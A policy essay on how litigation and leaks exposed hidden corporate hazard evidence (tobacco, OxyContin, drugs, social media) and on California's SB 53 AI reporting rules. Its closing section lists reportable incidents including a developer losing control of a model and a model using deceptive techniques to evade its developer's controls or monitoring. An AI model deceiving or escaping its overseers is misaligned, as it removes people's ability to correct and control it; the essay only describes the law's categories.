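In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research on smoking and cancer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) quote his survey and dozens of other internal papers in *Decades of Deceit*. All three represented Minnesota in its suit against the industry, so they chose the papers that helped their case. Teague had relied on published studies, which any government scientist could have read. The secret was that a company scientist found them convincing. Teague later recalled that the company's lawyers had advised against circulating the survey.

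On January 4, 1954, most of the large manufacturers answered the new research with a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". In it, they accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", according to *Report of Special Master*. Mark Gehan, a lawyer, later wrote that report for a Minnesota court, which had appointed him to examine the companies' claims of privilege. The research body the companies set up became the Council for Tobacco Research.

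In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), visited US tobacco companies to find out how many people there accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. They reported that everyone they met did, with one exception, who had no formal tie to a tobacco company. Private and public statements stayed far apart for decades:

| In private | In public |
|---|---|
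| 1961: Charles Ellis, a BAT scientist, wrote that "smokers are nicotine addicts" | 1988: The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, said that calling cigarettes addictive contradicted common sense |
| 1962: Alan Rodgman of R.J. Reynolds called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" | 1969: The Council for Tobacco Research said nobody had demonstrated that smoking causes any disease |
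| 1964: Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, advised managers to accept the Surgeon General's findings | After 1964: The industry circulated a pamphlet claiming that the Surgeon General had failed to establish cause and effect |

The best-known private document is a memo of July 17, 1963 by Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, BAT's US affiliate. He was planning how the industry should respond to the Surgeon General's coming report. He wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine".

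The memo contains a flat statement about addiction, but it is not an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The commentary in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, which reproduces long extracts, goes too far in treating it as one. Yeaman, a lawyer, listed lung cancer among the charges that the Surgeon General's committee would probably make, and wanted to challenge them, but thought the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoke played no part in the disease.

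The companies also kept their knowledge of addiction secret more successfully than their knowledge of lung cancer. The committee had asked the industry for relevant information, but the companies did not share what they knew about nicotine. The 1964 report called smoking a habit, not an addiction, and the Surgeon General did not reverse that judgment until 1988. There was little or no disclosure lag for lung cancer, but the lag for nicotine was about 31 years, counting from Yeaman's memo to its leak in 1994. By then, government scientists had already concluded independently that nicotine was addictive, 25 years after the memo.

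The companies also avoided learning about the hazards of smoking. In 1967 R.J. Reynolds opened an animal laboratory, known as the "mouse house", where early inhalation tests produced emphysema in mice. It closed the laboratory abruptly in 1970 and fired 26 scientists. The company gave business reasons, but a BAT memo from the time described a complaint from the president of Philip Morris and a "tacit agreement" among US companies not to do biological research in-house. Gehan found that the companies probably had such an agreement and had not rebutted the evidence for it. This is much more direct evidence of deliberate ignorance than Wagner had for chemical companies.

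### Why smokers kept losing in court

From the first lawsuits in 1954 until the mid-1990s, the industry paid nothing to smokers who sued. Ciresi and colleagues attribute the early defeats to smokers' inability to prove that cigarettes had caused their cancer. After a trial in Louisiana in 1960, the judge thought the jury had never got past the question of causation. Ciresi and colleagues think Teague's survey would surely have changed the verdict. That seems too confident, since the smoker's lawyers could have cited the same published studies. Still, an admission from the company's own scientist would have been more persuasive. In 1970 David Hardy, a lawyer for the industry, warned Brown & Williamson that the effect of such admissions on a judge and jury would "undoubtedly be devastating".

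In the 1963 memo, Yeaman explained the early cases differently. He wrote that the companies had won all but one of the cases that reached judgment by arguing assumption of risk, the rule that people who knowingly take a risk cannot claim damages for it. He suggested that the companies voluntarily print a warning on cigarette packs, partly to secure this defense in future cases. The industry did not do so, but Congress required a warning from 1966, which gave the companies the same legal benefit.

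By the 1980s the companies' main defense was that the risks were common knowledge. They argued that every pack carried a warning, every Surgeon General since 1964 had repeated it, and adults who kept smoking had made a choice. A survey that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 1990 gave this defense some support. Americans guessed on average that 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer, several times the true figure.

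People can know that smoking is dangerous without knowing how hard it will be to stop. In 1980 a Tobacco Institute employee, passing on a law firm's warning, wrote that the industry could not defend smoking as "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. The companies were also still disputing facts they said everyone knew. As late as 1998, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified that "everybody in the world believes smoking causes disease" and that he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking.

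The expense of litigation also hindered plaintiffs. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won a group of cases by making the other side spend all its money. Tobacco companies contested every request for documents and obtained confidentiality orders, so each new plaintiff's lawyer had to start again. In New Jersey, the family of Rose Cipollone won $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court overturned the award. After ten years of litigation, the family's law firm asked to withdraw from its remaining tobacco work.

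In the Cipollone case in 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that the federal warning law blocked many claims that companies had failed to warn smokers, but not claims of deliberate fraud. That made evidence of what executives had known and intended much more valuable, and most of it was in the companies' files.

### The leak and the Minnesota suit

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. *Tobacco Under Oath*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, presents their answers alongside Yeaman's memo, which became public a few weeks later. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had taken about 4,000 pages of the company's papers. Someone also anonymously sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco.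 *The move to open* recounts how tobacco companies sued to get the papers back and the university won.

Mississippi and then Minnesota sued the industry that year to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Because the states were suing over their own costs, the companies could not easily argue that the plaintiff had assumed the risk by choosing to smoke. Minnesota also sued under consumer protection laws that did not require it to prove that anyone had relied on the companies' statements. Neither advantage depended on secret papers, so the states would probably have had some of their later success without those papers.

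The companies first offered Minnesota only the documents they had produced in earlier cases. Many observers thought that was enough, but Minnesota refused. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, then produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million. Ciresi and colleagues put the total for all the companies at about 35 million pages, while the CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set* gives 27 million. The state's lawyers selected about 380,000 pages, or roughly 1%, as key.

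To find those pages, Minnesota needed the indexes that industry lawyers had made of their own files. Getting them took 16 months and eight court orders. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick calculated that, without an index, five lawyers reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day would need nine years to get through nine million pages.

### The crime-fraud exception

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged, many of them about science. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 research reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, who testified that these analyses had mostly been "channeled through the lawyers". The *Upjohn* ruling did not protect the facts in these reports, but someone still had to examine the documents to decide which ones contained legal advice.

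Minnesota's lawyers therefore also relied on the crime-fraud exception. Privilege does not protect communications in which a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The exception covers planned or continuing wrongdoing, so a client who asks for advice about a past fraud may keep the protection. In Minnesota, the party seeking the documents had to present enough initial evidence that the communication furthered a crime or fraud and was closely related to it. It did not have to prove the fraud, which might have been impossible without the withheld documents.

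As evidence, the state contrasted the industry's promises since 1954 with its internal papers. In May 1997 Judge Fitzpatrick ruled that this was enough to proceed. The judge cautioned that the order was not a finding that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*.

The companies wanted a separate decision on every document. Fitzpatrick estimated that spending even five minutes on each would take one person more than six years, so the court sorted them into 14 categories and Gehan read samples. In February 1998 Gehan recommended releasing four categories, about 39,000 documents, mostly on scientific research and public statements. Gehan found that some had never been privileged and that others had lost their privilege because of the exception. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds objected that taking away privilege without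 reading the documents was not "an accepted procedure", according to the Minnesota Daily. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused on April 6 to delay the release.

About five-sixths of the withheld documents stayed secret, and some of those released proved less than the state had hoped. In one memo, an R.J. Reynolds manager discussed removing reports from the research files if the defense of lawsuits required it. But the Minnesota Daily reported that nothing presented in court on the day the memo appeared showed that the company had done so.

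Imwinkelried and McCall, in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, welcome the case's message about legal ethics but argue that it neglects the public interest in product safety research. Making companies disclose such research could give them more reason not to test their products. Gehan's approach partly offset this, because a company could also lose its privilege for failing to research a product's safety properly.

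### What the FDA did with evidence of intent

Federal law defines drugs to include any product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long held that it could not regulate cigarettes unless their sellers made health claims. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's refusal to act, because campaigners had not shown that manufacturers intended cigarettes to work as drugs.

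William Dunn, a scientist at Philip Morris, explained in a 1980 memo that tobacco company lawyers feared nicotine research could look like an acknowledgment that nicotine was a drug. The research could continue, Dunn wrote, but "we must not be visible about it".

In August 1996 the FDA declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes devices for delivering it. As part of its evidence of the companies' intent, it cited their own research and statements, including papers from the Brown & Williamson leak. Its rule banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted vending machines and advertising that reached children. The FDA had already said in February 1994 that it was considering such a step, so the leak did not start the process. FDA investigators also gathered evidence from patents and industry insiders. The agency still lacked some documents it could have used, such as Dunn's 1980 memo, which Philip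 Morris withheld until 1998.

The industry sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FDA lacked authority over tobacco. The majority was willing to assume that a manufacturer could intend its product to act as a drug without making any health claim, but it decided the case on other grounds. The drug laws would have required the FDA to ban a product as dangerous as the agency said cigarettes were, yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that sales would continue. The company papers had given the FDA useful evidence but could not give it legal authority.

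### Settlements, a fraud ruling and the 2009 Act

Minnesota's case settled on May 8, 1998, just before it would have gone to the jury. The industry agreed to pay about $6.1 billion over 25 years to the state and $469 million to its co-plaintiff, the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota. The companies also had to take down cigarette billboards and keep their documents open to the public at depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. They blamed the state's strict consumer protection laws and a judge they called biased, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008).

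That November, the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states. The companies promised to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years, limit their marketing and make further disclosures. Together the two settlements led to the release of about 70 million pages, according to *Open Doorway to Truth* (Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues, 2009). A settlement is a contract, so it binds only the companies that sign it.

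The federal government brought its own case against the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law first aimed at organized crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and their control over how much nicotine cigarettes delivered. The companies' internal papers were essential to the ruling because the government had to prove what the companies knew.

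An appeals court had already barred Kessler from making the companies give up past profits. She ordered them to publish corrective statements, but after years of appeals these first appeared in newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. Her order on documents had a quicker effect. The disclosure duties from the state lawsuits ran out in 2010, but the federal case extended them to 2021 (Muggli, Crystal and Klausner, 2014). The companies had also tried and failed to close the Minnesota depository.

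In June 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over how companies make, market and sell tobacco products. The Act required the agency to reissue most of its 1996 rule, which took effect in 2010, 14 years after the FDA first published it. Congress cited Kessler's ruling in the text of the Act, which is the clearest link between the companies' files and the statute. The Act also requires manufacturers to send the FDA the documents they produce on the health and behavioral effects of their products, so the agency no longer has to wait for a lawsuit or a leak to see that research.

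### What would have happened without the documents?

Governments adopted some tobacco regulation without access to the companies' secret papers. Congress required warnings two years after the Surgeon General's report and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Norway banned all tobacco advertising in 1975. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 25% in the mid-1990s, before most of the documents came out.

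Hurt and colleagues rank the documents' release among the few events that have affected tobacco control most dramatically. Two of them, Richard Hurt and Channing Robertson, had been expert witnesses for Minnesota. The order of events supports only part of the group's claim. In June 1997 the industry offered $368.5 billion to settle the states' claims nationally, and by January 1998 it had settled separately with Mississippi, Florida and Texas. The 39,000 documents were released later, so their contents cannot have caused the offer or those settlements, though the earlier leak and the millions of pages already produced may well have. Unlike the other manufacturers, Liggett had also already settled with states and waived its claims of privilege.

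The disclosed documents may even have delayed FDA regulation. The settlement proposed in 1997 would have given the agency authority over tobacco in exchange for limits on lawsuits, but it needed Congress's approval. In early 1998, former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and others argued that the growing disclosures made any concession to the industry unnecessary. A bill based on the settlement died in the Senate that June, and the FDA did not gain authority over tobacco for another 11 years. How much this argument mattered is unclear, because the companies had also turned against the bill after senators increased the amount they would have to pay and removed much of their legal protection.

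Without the documents, the states would probably still have sued and won some money, since their main legal advantage was that the companies could not blame them for choosing to smoke. The FDA would have had a weaker case for its 1996 rule, which failed anyway. The 2006 fraud ruling would have been the least likely result. Congress might still have passed something like the 2009 Act, because the Supreme Court had left it to decide whether the FDA could regulate tobacco, and Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, had come to support FDA regulation. But legislators would have had much less evidence that the companies had designed cigarettes to keep people smoking.

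## Why does evidence from lawsuits so often come late or stay sealed?

Smokers first sued tobacco companies in 1954, but most of the companies' documents did not become public until the 1990s. Evidence from a lawsuit has to pass through several stages before the public or a regulator sees it, and it can be held up at any of them.

The imaginary solvent company's 2003 rat study reached EPA only in 2012. Nobody can sue until the solvent has hurt someone. If a painter who uses it develops liver cancer in 2007, the painter has to suspect the solvent, find a lawyer who will pay for expert witnesses, and file a claim that survives the company's request to dismiss it. Many lawsuits get no further. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a third or more of federal civil cases never involve any discovery.

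If the case survives, the company hands over the rat study in 2009, but under a protective order that stops the painter's lawyers from sending it to EPA. Court filings are normally public, but if the lawyers file the study to support an argument, the judge can seal it. In 2010 the company settles, so there is no trial where a witness might describe the study in open court, and EPA still doesn't have it.

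The rules once required lawyers to file discovery material with the court, where anyone could read it, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019). Changes in the 1980s and 1990s let the two sides exchange documents privately. Companies had pushed for the changes, which also spared court clerks from handling huge quantities of paper.

### How OxyContin's records stayed secret

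In 2001 West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue Pharma over its marketing of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, which Purdue said relieved pain for 12 hours per dose. Purdue gave the state's lawyers thousands of pages under a protective order. When Purdue asked Judge Booker Stephens to end the case before trial, the state filed some of those pages in response, and both sides had agreed to file them under seal.

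In 2004 Judge Stephens ruled that this evidence could convince a jury that Purdue's sales pitch was dangerously false. Purdue settled for $10 million almost immediately, and the papers stayed sealed in a courthouse vault. State law required the judge to weigh the public interest before sealing them and to give reasons, but Reuters found that Stephens had done neither. Stephens later said that both sides had agreed on secrecy and requested it. At least 16 other judges let the parties seal Purdue's documents without explanation.

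Philip Thomas, a lawyer who represented a nurse in Mississippi, received more than 250 boxes of Purdue's records and asked to send 21 documents to the FDA. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge agreed. Purdue told Reuters that it had already given the FDA "all or most" of the 21 documents, and that they were not the kind of scientific information the agency usually relies on. If so, the judge's order withheld information from doctors and patients more than from the FDA.

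The public learned in 2016 what the sealed papers contained, when the Los Angeles Times obtained copies. They showed that the drug often wore off early and that Purdue's sales staff responded to doctors' concerns by recommending larger doses. By Reuters' count, 245,000 people had died of opioid overdoses in the 12 years since Stephens's ruling.

It is unclear how many opioid overdose deaths earlier publication of the lawsuit evidence would have prevented, partly because heroin and other illegal drugs caused a growing share of them. Bad publicity also had less effect on OxyContin sales than one might expect. Three Purdue executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the drug's marketing in 2007, and sales passed $2 billion the next year.

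### How common is this secrecy?

The Purdue investigation was part of a Reuters series called "Hidden Injustice". In *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion*, Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress that the reporters spent months reading the court records of 115 of the largest groups of product lawsuits that federal courts had handled over 20 years. In each group, one judge handled many similar claims. The 115 groups included nearly 250,000 claims of death or injury.

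Judges let the parties seal evidence relevant to public health and safety in 55 of the 115 cases, according to Claims Journal (2019), which republished part of the Reuters series. In 85% of those 55 cases, the judge gave no explanation. Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) reported that in 45 cases a broad protective order let the parties mark almost any document as confidential.

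The reporters could not read the sealed documents, so they worked out the contents from unredacted passages and other public filings. Their count shows that judges often seal safety evidence without giving reasons, but not how often regulators would have learned anything new from it.

Engstrom and colleagues studied protective orders on a much larger scale, in the records of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2012. They labeled 2,250 entries by hand to train software that searched nearly 80 million entries for requests for protective orders. Both sides jointly made about 45% of the requests, roughly double the share in an earlier study. Joint requests appeared in only 2.8% of all cases, but in 8.5% of cases filed in 2012 where the defendant had answered the complaint.

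Judges fully or partly refused 4.1% of joint requests. Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 requests, 54% had never refused one. Of the 300 granted orders the researchers read, only 17% included a reason specific to the case.

The high approval rate may have causes other than careless judging. Some judges may have asked for changes informally before the lawyers filed a request, and two regional appeals courts let judges approve joint requests without checking for good cause. But in the three regions where appeals courts clearly require that check, only 24% of the orders mentioned good cause. The pattern also seems to have continued after the study period. *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (Endo, 2020) examined 100 joint proposals from January 2018 and found that courts had rejected five.

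Sealing a court filing is supposed to be harder than getting a protective order, because the public has a right to see what judges base their decisions on. In practice it is nearly as easy, according to Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026), which summarizes a newer study by many of the same researchers.

| | Protective order | Sealing order |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps secret | Documents exchanged in discovery | Documents filed with the court |
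| Usual legal test | "Good cause" | A "compelling" reason |
| Requests that nobody contests | About 45% | About 75% |
| Requests granted | About 96% of joint requests | About 90% |
| Orders that do not mention a legal test | 68% | About half |

Neither study measured how many of these orders hid a hazard. Many cover business disputes, or private matters such as employees' personnel files.

### The case for confidentiality

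Almost everyone in this debate accepts that courts should protect trade secrets and personal privacy. A rival should not get a company's formula by suing it, and patients who sue a drug maker should not have to make their medical records public.

Confidentiality can also get evidence to the injured person sooner. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery* (2012), a guide for judges, notes that parties often hand over documents more willingly when the documents won't become public. Without a protective order, a company may contest one request after another, as the tobacco companies did. Plaintiffs' lawyers must put their own clients first, and a client with medical bills gains little from a long fight to make documents public. Lance Cooper, who represented the Melton family against General Motors, told Engstrom and colleagues that plaintiffs' lawyers want the documents "as soon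 as possible".

Opponents of reform add that limits on secrecy could backfire. Companies might push more disputes into private arbitration, where the public sees even less. Judges might also refuse to order discovery of sensitive documents if the documents could not be kept confidential. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that judges would do this, because a document sensitive enough to justify refusing discovery would surely also justify a protective order. Some reformers predict that limits would speed cases up, since a company that could not count on secrecy might make a generous settlement offer before discovery began. Neither side has much evidence for its predictions.

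In a 1991 article, the law professor Arthur Miller wrote that no data showed that court secrecy harmed public health, and opponents of reform cited the article for decades. Miller has since told Reuters that the news agency's analysis helps fill that gap in the data, and that judges should explain why they seal anything related to public health.

These are good reasons to keep documents from competitors and, at least early in a case, from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep safety test results from a regulator, which routinely handles trade secrets and can keep them confidential.

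### What drug lawsuits added to the duty to report

Drug companies already have to report side effects to the FDA, so lawsuits over drugs show what discovery can add to a reporting duty. In 2007 Kesselheim and Avorn, in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks*, reviewed lawsuits and government investigations involving eight drugs. They found that reporting had failed in several ways:

- Bayer received reports by 1999 suggesting that its cholesterol drug Baycol carried ten times the usual risk of a dangerous muscle breakdown, but did not process all of them. An official wrote of bad news that "if we don't have it, we can't give it to" the FDA.
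- The makers of the diabetes drug Rezulin described abnormal liver tests as at least three times the normal level, when some were more than 20 times normal.
- Companies had to report side effects seen abroad only if they were "serious and unexpected". The maker of the diet drug Redux may not have considered early heart valve problems serious, so it did not send the FDA those cases.

The FDA was sometimes at fault. Belgian officials warned it about the heart valves in 1995. The agency also negotiated for five years over warnings on the heartburn drug Propulsid, although it already had reports of harm.

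In the best-known case, involving the painkiller Vioxx, doctors were the ones who lacked information. In 2000 a medical journal published a major trial of the drug that left out some of the patients' heart attacks. The journal learned of the omission five years later, through a subpoena in the Vioxx lawsuits. The FDA had known about the missing heart attacks since early 2001 at the latest, so there was little lag in disclosure to the regulator. The journal's discovery came too late to protect patients, because the manufacturer, Merck, had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004 after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. The main effect of the discovery was to make journals more suspicious of company-funded studies.

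A lawsuit over the antidepressant Paxil changed the rules for other drugs. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline in June 2004 for failing to publish trials that found a higher risk of suicidal behavior in adolescents. The company argued that federal law restricted what it could tell doctors about the trials because the FDA had not approved Paxil for that age group. It settled in August and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

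The FDA warning about antidepressants and suicide that Kesselheim and Avorn attribute to the New York case is dated March 22, 2004, more than two months before Spitzer sued. The suit contributed more by strengthening demand for public registers, which list trials when they begin so that companies cannot easily hide the ones that go badly. That September, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials. In 2007 Congress required companies to register most later-stage drug trials and to post many of the results, so outsiders can now look for missing trials without suing.

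Other settlements kept the evidence secret. In 2005 Eli Lilly agreed to pay $690 million to settle more than 8,000 lawsuits over its antipsychotic Zyprexa. The terms barred publication of the discovery documents. David Egilman, an expert witness in a related case, gave some of Lilly's papers to The New York Times. They showed that the company had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. Lilly threatened to seek criminal sanctions, and Egilman agreed to pay it $100,000. Lilly later pleaded guilty and paid $1.4 billion to resolve charges of illegal marketing. The FDA had already required a stronger diabetes warning in 2003, before either the settlement or the leak.

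Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that had already led to lawsuits, so their review cannot show how often lawsuits uncover real hazards. Lawsuits can also lead a company to withdraw a good product, as happened with Bendectin, a nausea drug. It was probably safe, but plaintiffs used flawed science to claim that it caused birth defects.

### What the social media lawsuits revealed

Since 2022, plaintiffs have filed thousands of lawsuits accusing social media companies of designing their apps to hook children. Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already leaked some of the company's research on teenagers. The lawsuits then gave plaintiffs access to far more of the companies' files. According to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026), a central allegation is that Meta knew from its own researchers about the harm.

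A plaintiffs' brief that became public in November 2025 describes a 2020 Meta study code-named Project Mercury. The study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and says it did so because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The study also covered Facebook users in general, so it is weak evidence about children. But Meta could have run a better study, and the plaintiffs allege that it stopped researching the question instead.

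Some evidence about TikTok became public by accident. In October 2024, poorly redacted pages in Kentucky's lawsuit showed that TikTok had tested a tool for limiting screen time and found that it cut teenagers' use by only about a minute and a half a day. TikTok said the documents were old and quoted out of context.

The companies lost the first trials. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their platforms as a child, one day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles judge let the $6 million award stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed. In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to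 pay $567M*, 2026).

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. It covered claims by 29 states that Meta had illegally collected children's data, and claims by four of those states under their consumer protection laws. The other 25 states expected to try their consumer protection claims later. Meta disputed the allegations and said it had "listened to parents" and conducted in-depth research (Ortutay, 2026, *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet*).

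Meta settled for $16.68 billion eight days into a trial that could have lasted eight weeks (Jones, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026). It also agreed to make sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook (Ruwitch, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The jury had not yet heard from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who was expected to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

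State attorneys general clearly used the companies' documents, but the evidence that those documents led to new laws is weaker. The US Senate passed a children's online safety bill in July 2024, which did not become law that session, and Australia's parliament voted that November to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Both votes came a year or more before the Project Mercury brief became public. The clearest binding result of the lawsuits is the settlement, which requires changes from Meta but not from its competitors.

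### Would sunshine laws help?

Sunshine laws limit judges' power to keep evidence of public hazards secret. Between 1990 and 1994, state legislators introduced 93 proposals to restrict protective orders, which courts use to keep evidence confidential, but only a few succeeded. Texas made it harder for courts to hide documents about public health and safety, and Florida banned orders that conceal a "public hazard". Washington and Louisiana passed weaker versions. Under Virginia's law, courts cannot stop lawyers in injury cases from sharing documents with lawyers in similar cases, which makes it cheaper for the next person to sue.

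Members of Congress introduced a Sunshine in Litigation Act every few years from the late 1980s to the late 2010s, and it failed each time. Similar bills introduced in California and Washington, D.C., in 2022 also failed.

Little is known about whether the state laws bring hazards to light sooner, and their wording limits their reach. Florida's law defines a public hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", which may not cover a danger that a company has so far seen only in rats. State laws may also have little effect on cases in federal court, where judges follow federal rules on discovery.

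Stanford Law School proposes a federal rule that would require compelling reasons for sealing and award legal fees to outsiders who successfully challenge secrecy. Most appeals courts already demand compelling reasons, but judges overlook the requirement when nobody objects. Without the fees to encourage objections, judges could overlook the new rule too.

A narrower remedy would let lawyers share safety evidence with regulators even when a protective order covers it. NHTSA, the car safety agency, recommended this to judges in 2016, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission later did the same. The FDA has not made this recommendation and told Reuters it already has the tools it needs. In 2017 NHTSA opened an investigation into Goodyear motor-home tires, partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records.

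An earlier case suggests that such evidence can lead to a rule. In 2004 a Los Angeles judge released General Motors' research on roof strength to plaintiffs who wanted to give it to regulators, and in 2009 the government tightened its decades-old standard. The timing doesn't prove the research caused the change. An agency may also do nothing with the evidence it gets. NHTSA's former chief lawyer said the agency could have acted sooner on GM's ignition switch if not for the protective order in the Melton case, but it had failed to act on similar evidence since 2007.

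Settlements can also require publication, as Minnesota's did with its tobacco depository and Juul's did in 2023. But the plaintiff has to care enough about publication to insist on it, perhaps by accepting less money. A state can do that more easily than a sick person, though West Virginia still agreed to keep Purdue's records secret. Publication also comes only when the case ends. In the solvent example, such a settlement would have released the rat study in 2010, whereas an exception for regulators could have given it to EPA in 2009.

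## What must AI developers tell governments, and when?

Discovery normally begins only after someone hurt by a product sues. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some risks and incidents directly to officials, which could get evidence to them sooner. The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that use more than a set amount of computing power to train AI models.

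In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three experts how the state should approach the technology. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would disclose the risks they find, because they know the most about their models, and independent outsiders would check the disclosures.

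The experts drew this lesson partly from tobacco and oil companies. They describe a 1980 booklet in which the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, was optimistic about continued fossil fuel use. Six months earlier, an engineer had warned the association's secret task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The experts argue that outside assessment of the risks could have given policymakers better evidence.

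These precedents make a stronger case for verification than for reporting. Officials already had good evidence on lung cancer and global warming, so confidential reports from the companies would have told them little new. An independent assessor, however, could have contradicted the companies' public claims. Reporting would have helped more with nicotine, because the companies kept secret what they knew about addiction. The California experts caution that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

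### What California requires

Governor Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any company that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that also has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties.

| What the developer must disclose | When | Who receives it |
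|---|---|---|
| A report on each new model | By the time of release | The public |
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks (large developers only) | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days | The public |
| A critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
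| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Cal OES, in confidence |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that this is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But this approach lets each company write the rules that the state will hold it to, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep them vague.

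California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. A company that breaks its own published framework commits a violation. DuPont faced a higher theoretical maximum for withholding its PFAS evidence, because fines under the chemicals law add up daily.

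SB 53 allows incident reports to be brief. Under its reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

The public cannot obtain these reports because the law exempts them from California's public records act. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The provision allowing this does not mention the summaries of internal risk, which Cal OES must restrict to staff who specifically need them.

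From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must combine and anonymize the information, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Few companies train models this large, so officials may have to keep the report vague to avoid revealing which companies were involved in which incidents.

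### Three of the four reportable incidents require harm

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, quotes the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
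- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If thieves copy the weights of a leading model and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer has no duty to report the theft as an incident. It also has no duty to report a model that escapes its control and does only financial damage, unless the damage is large enough to count as a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the government and the public would usually know about the harm in the first three categories even without a report.

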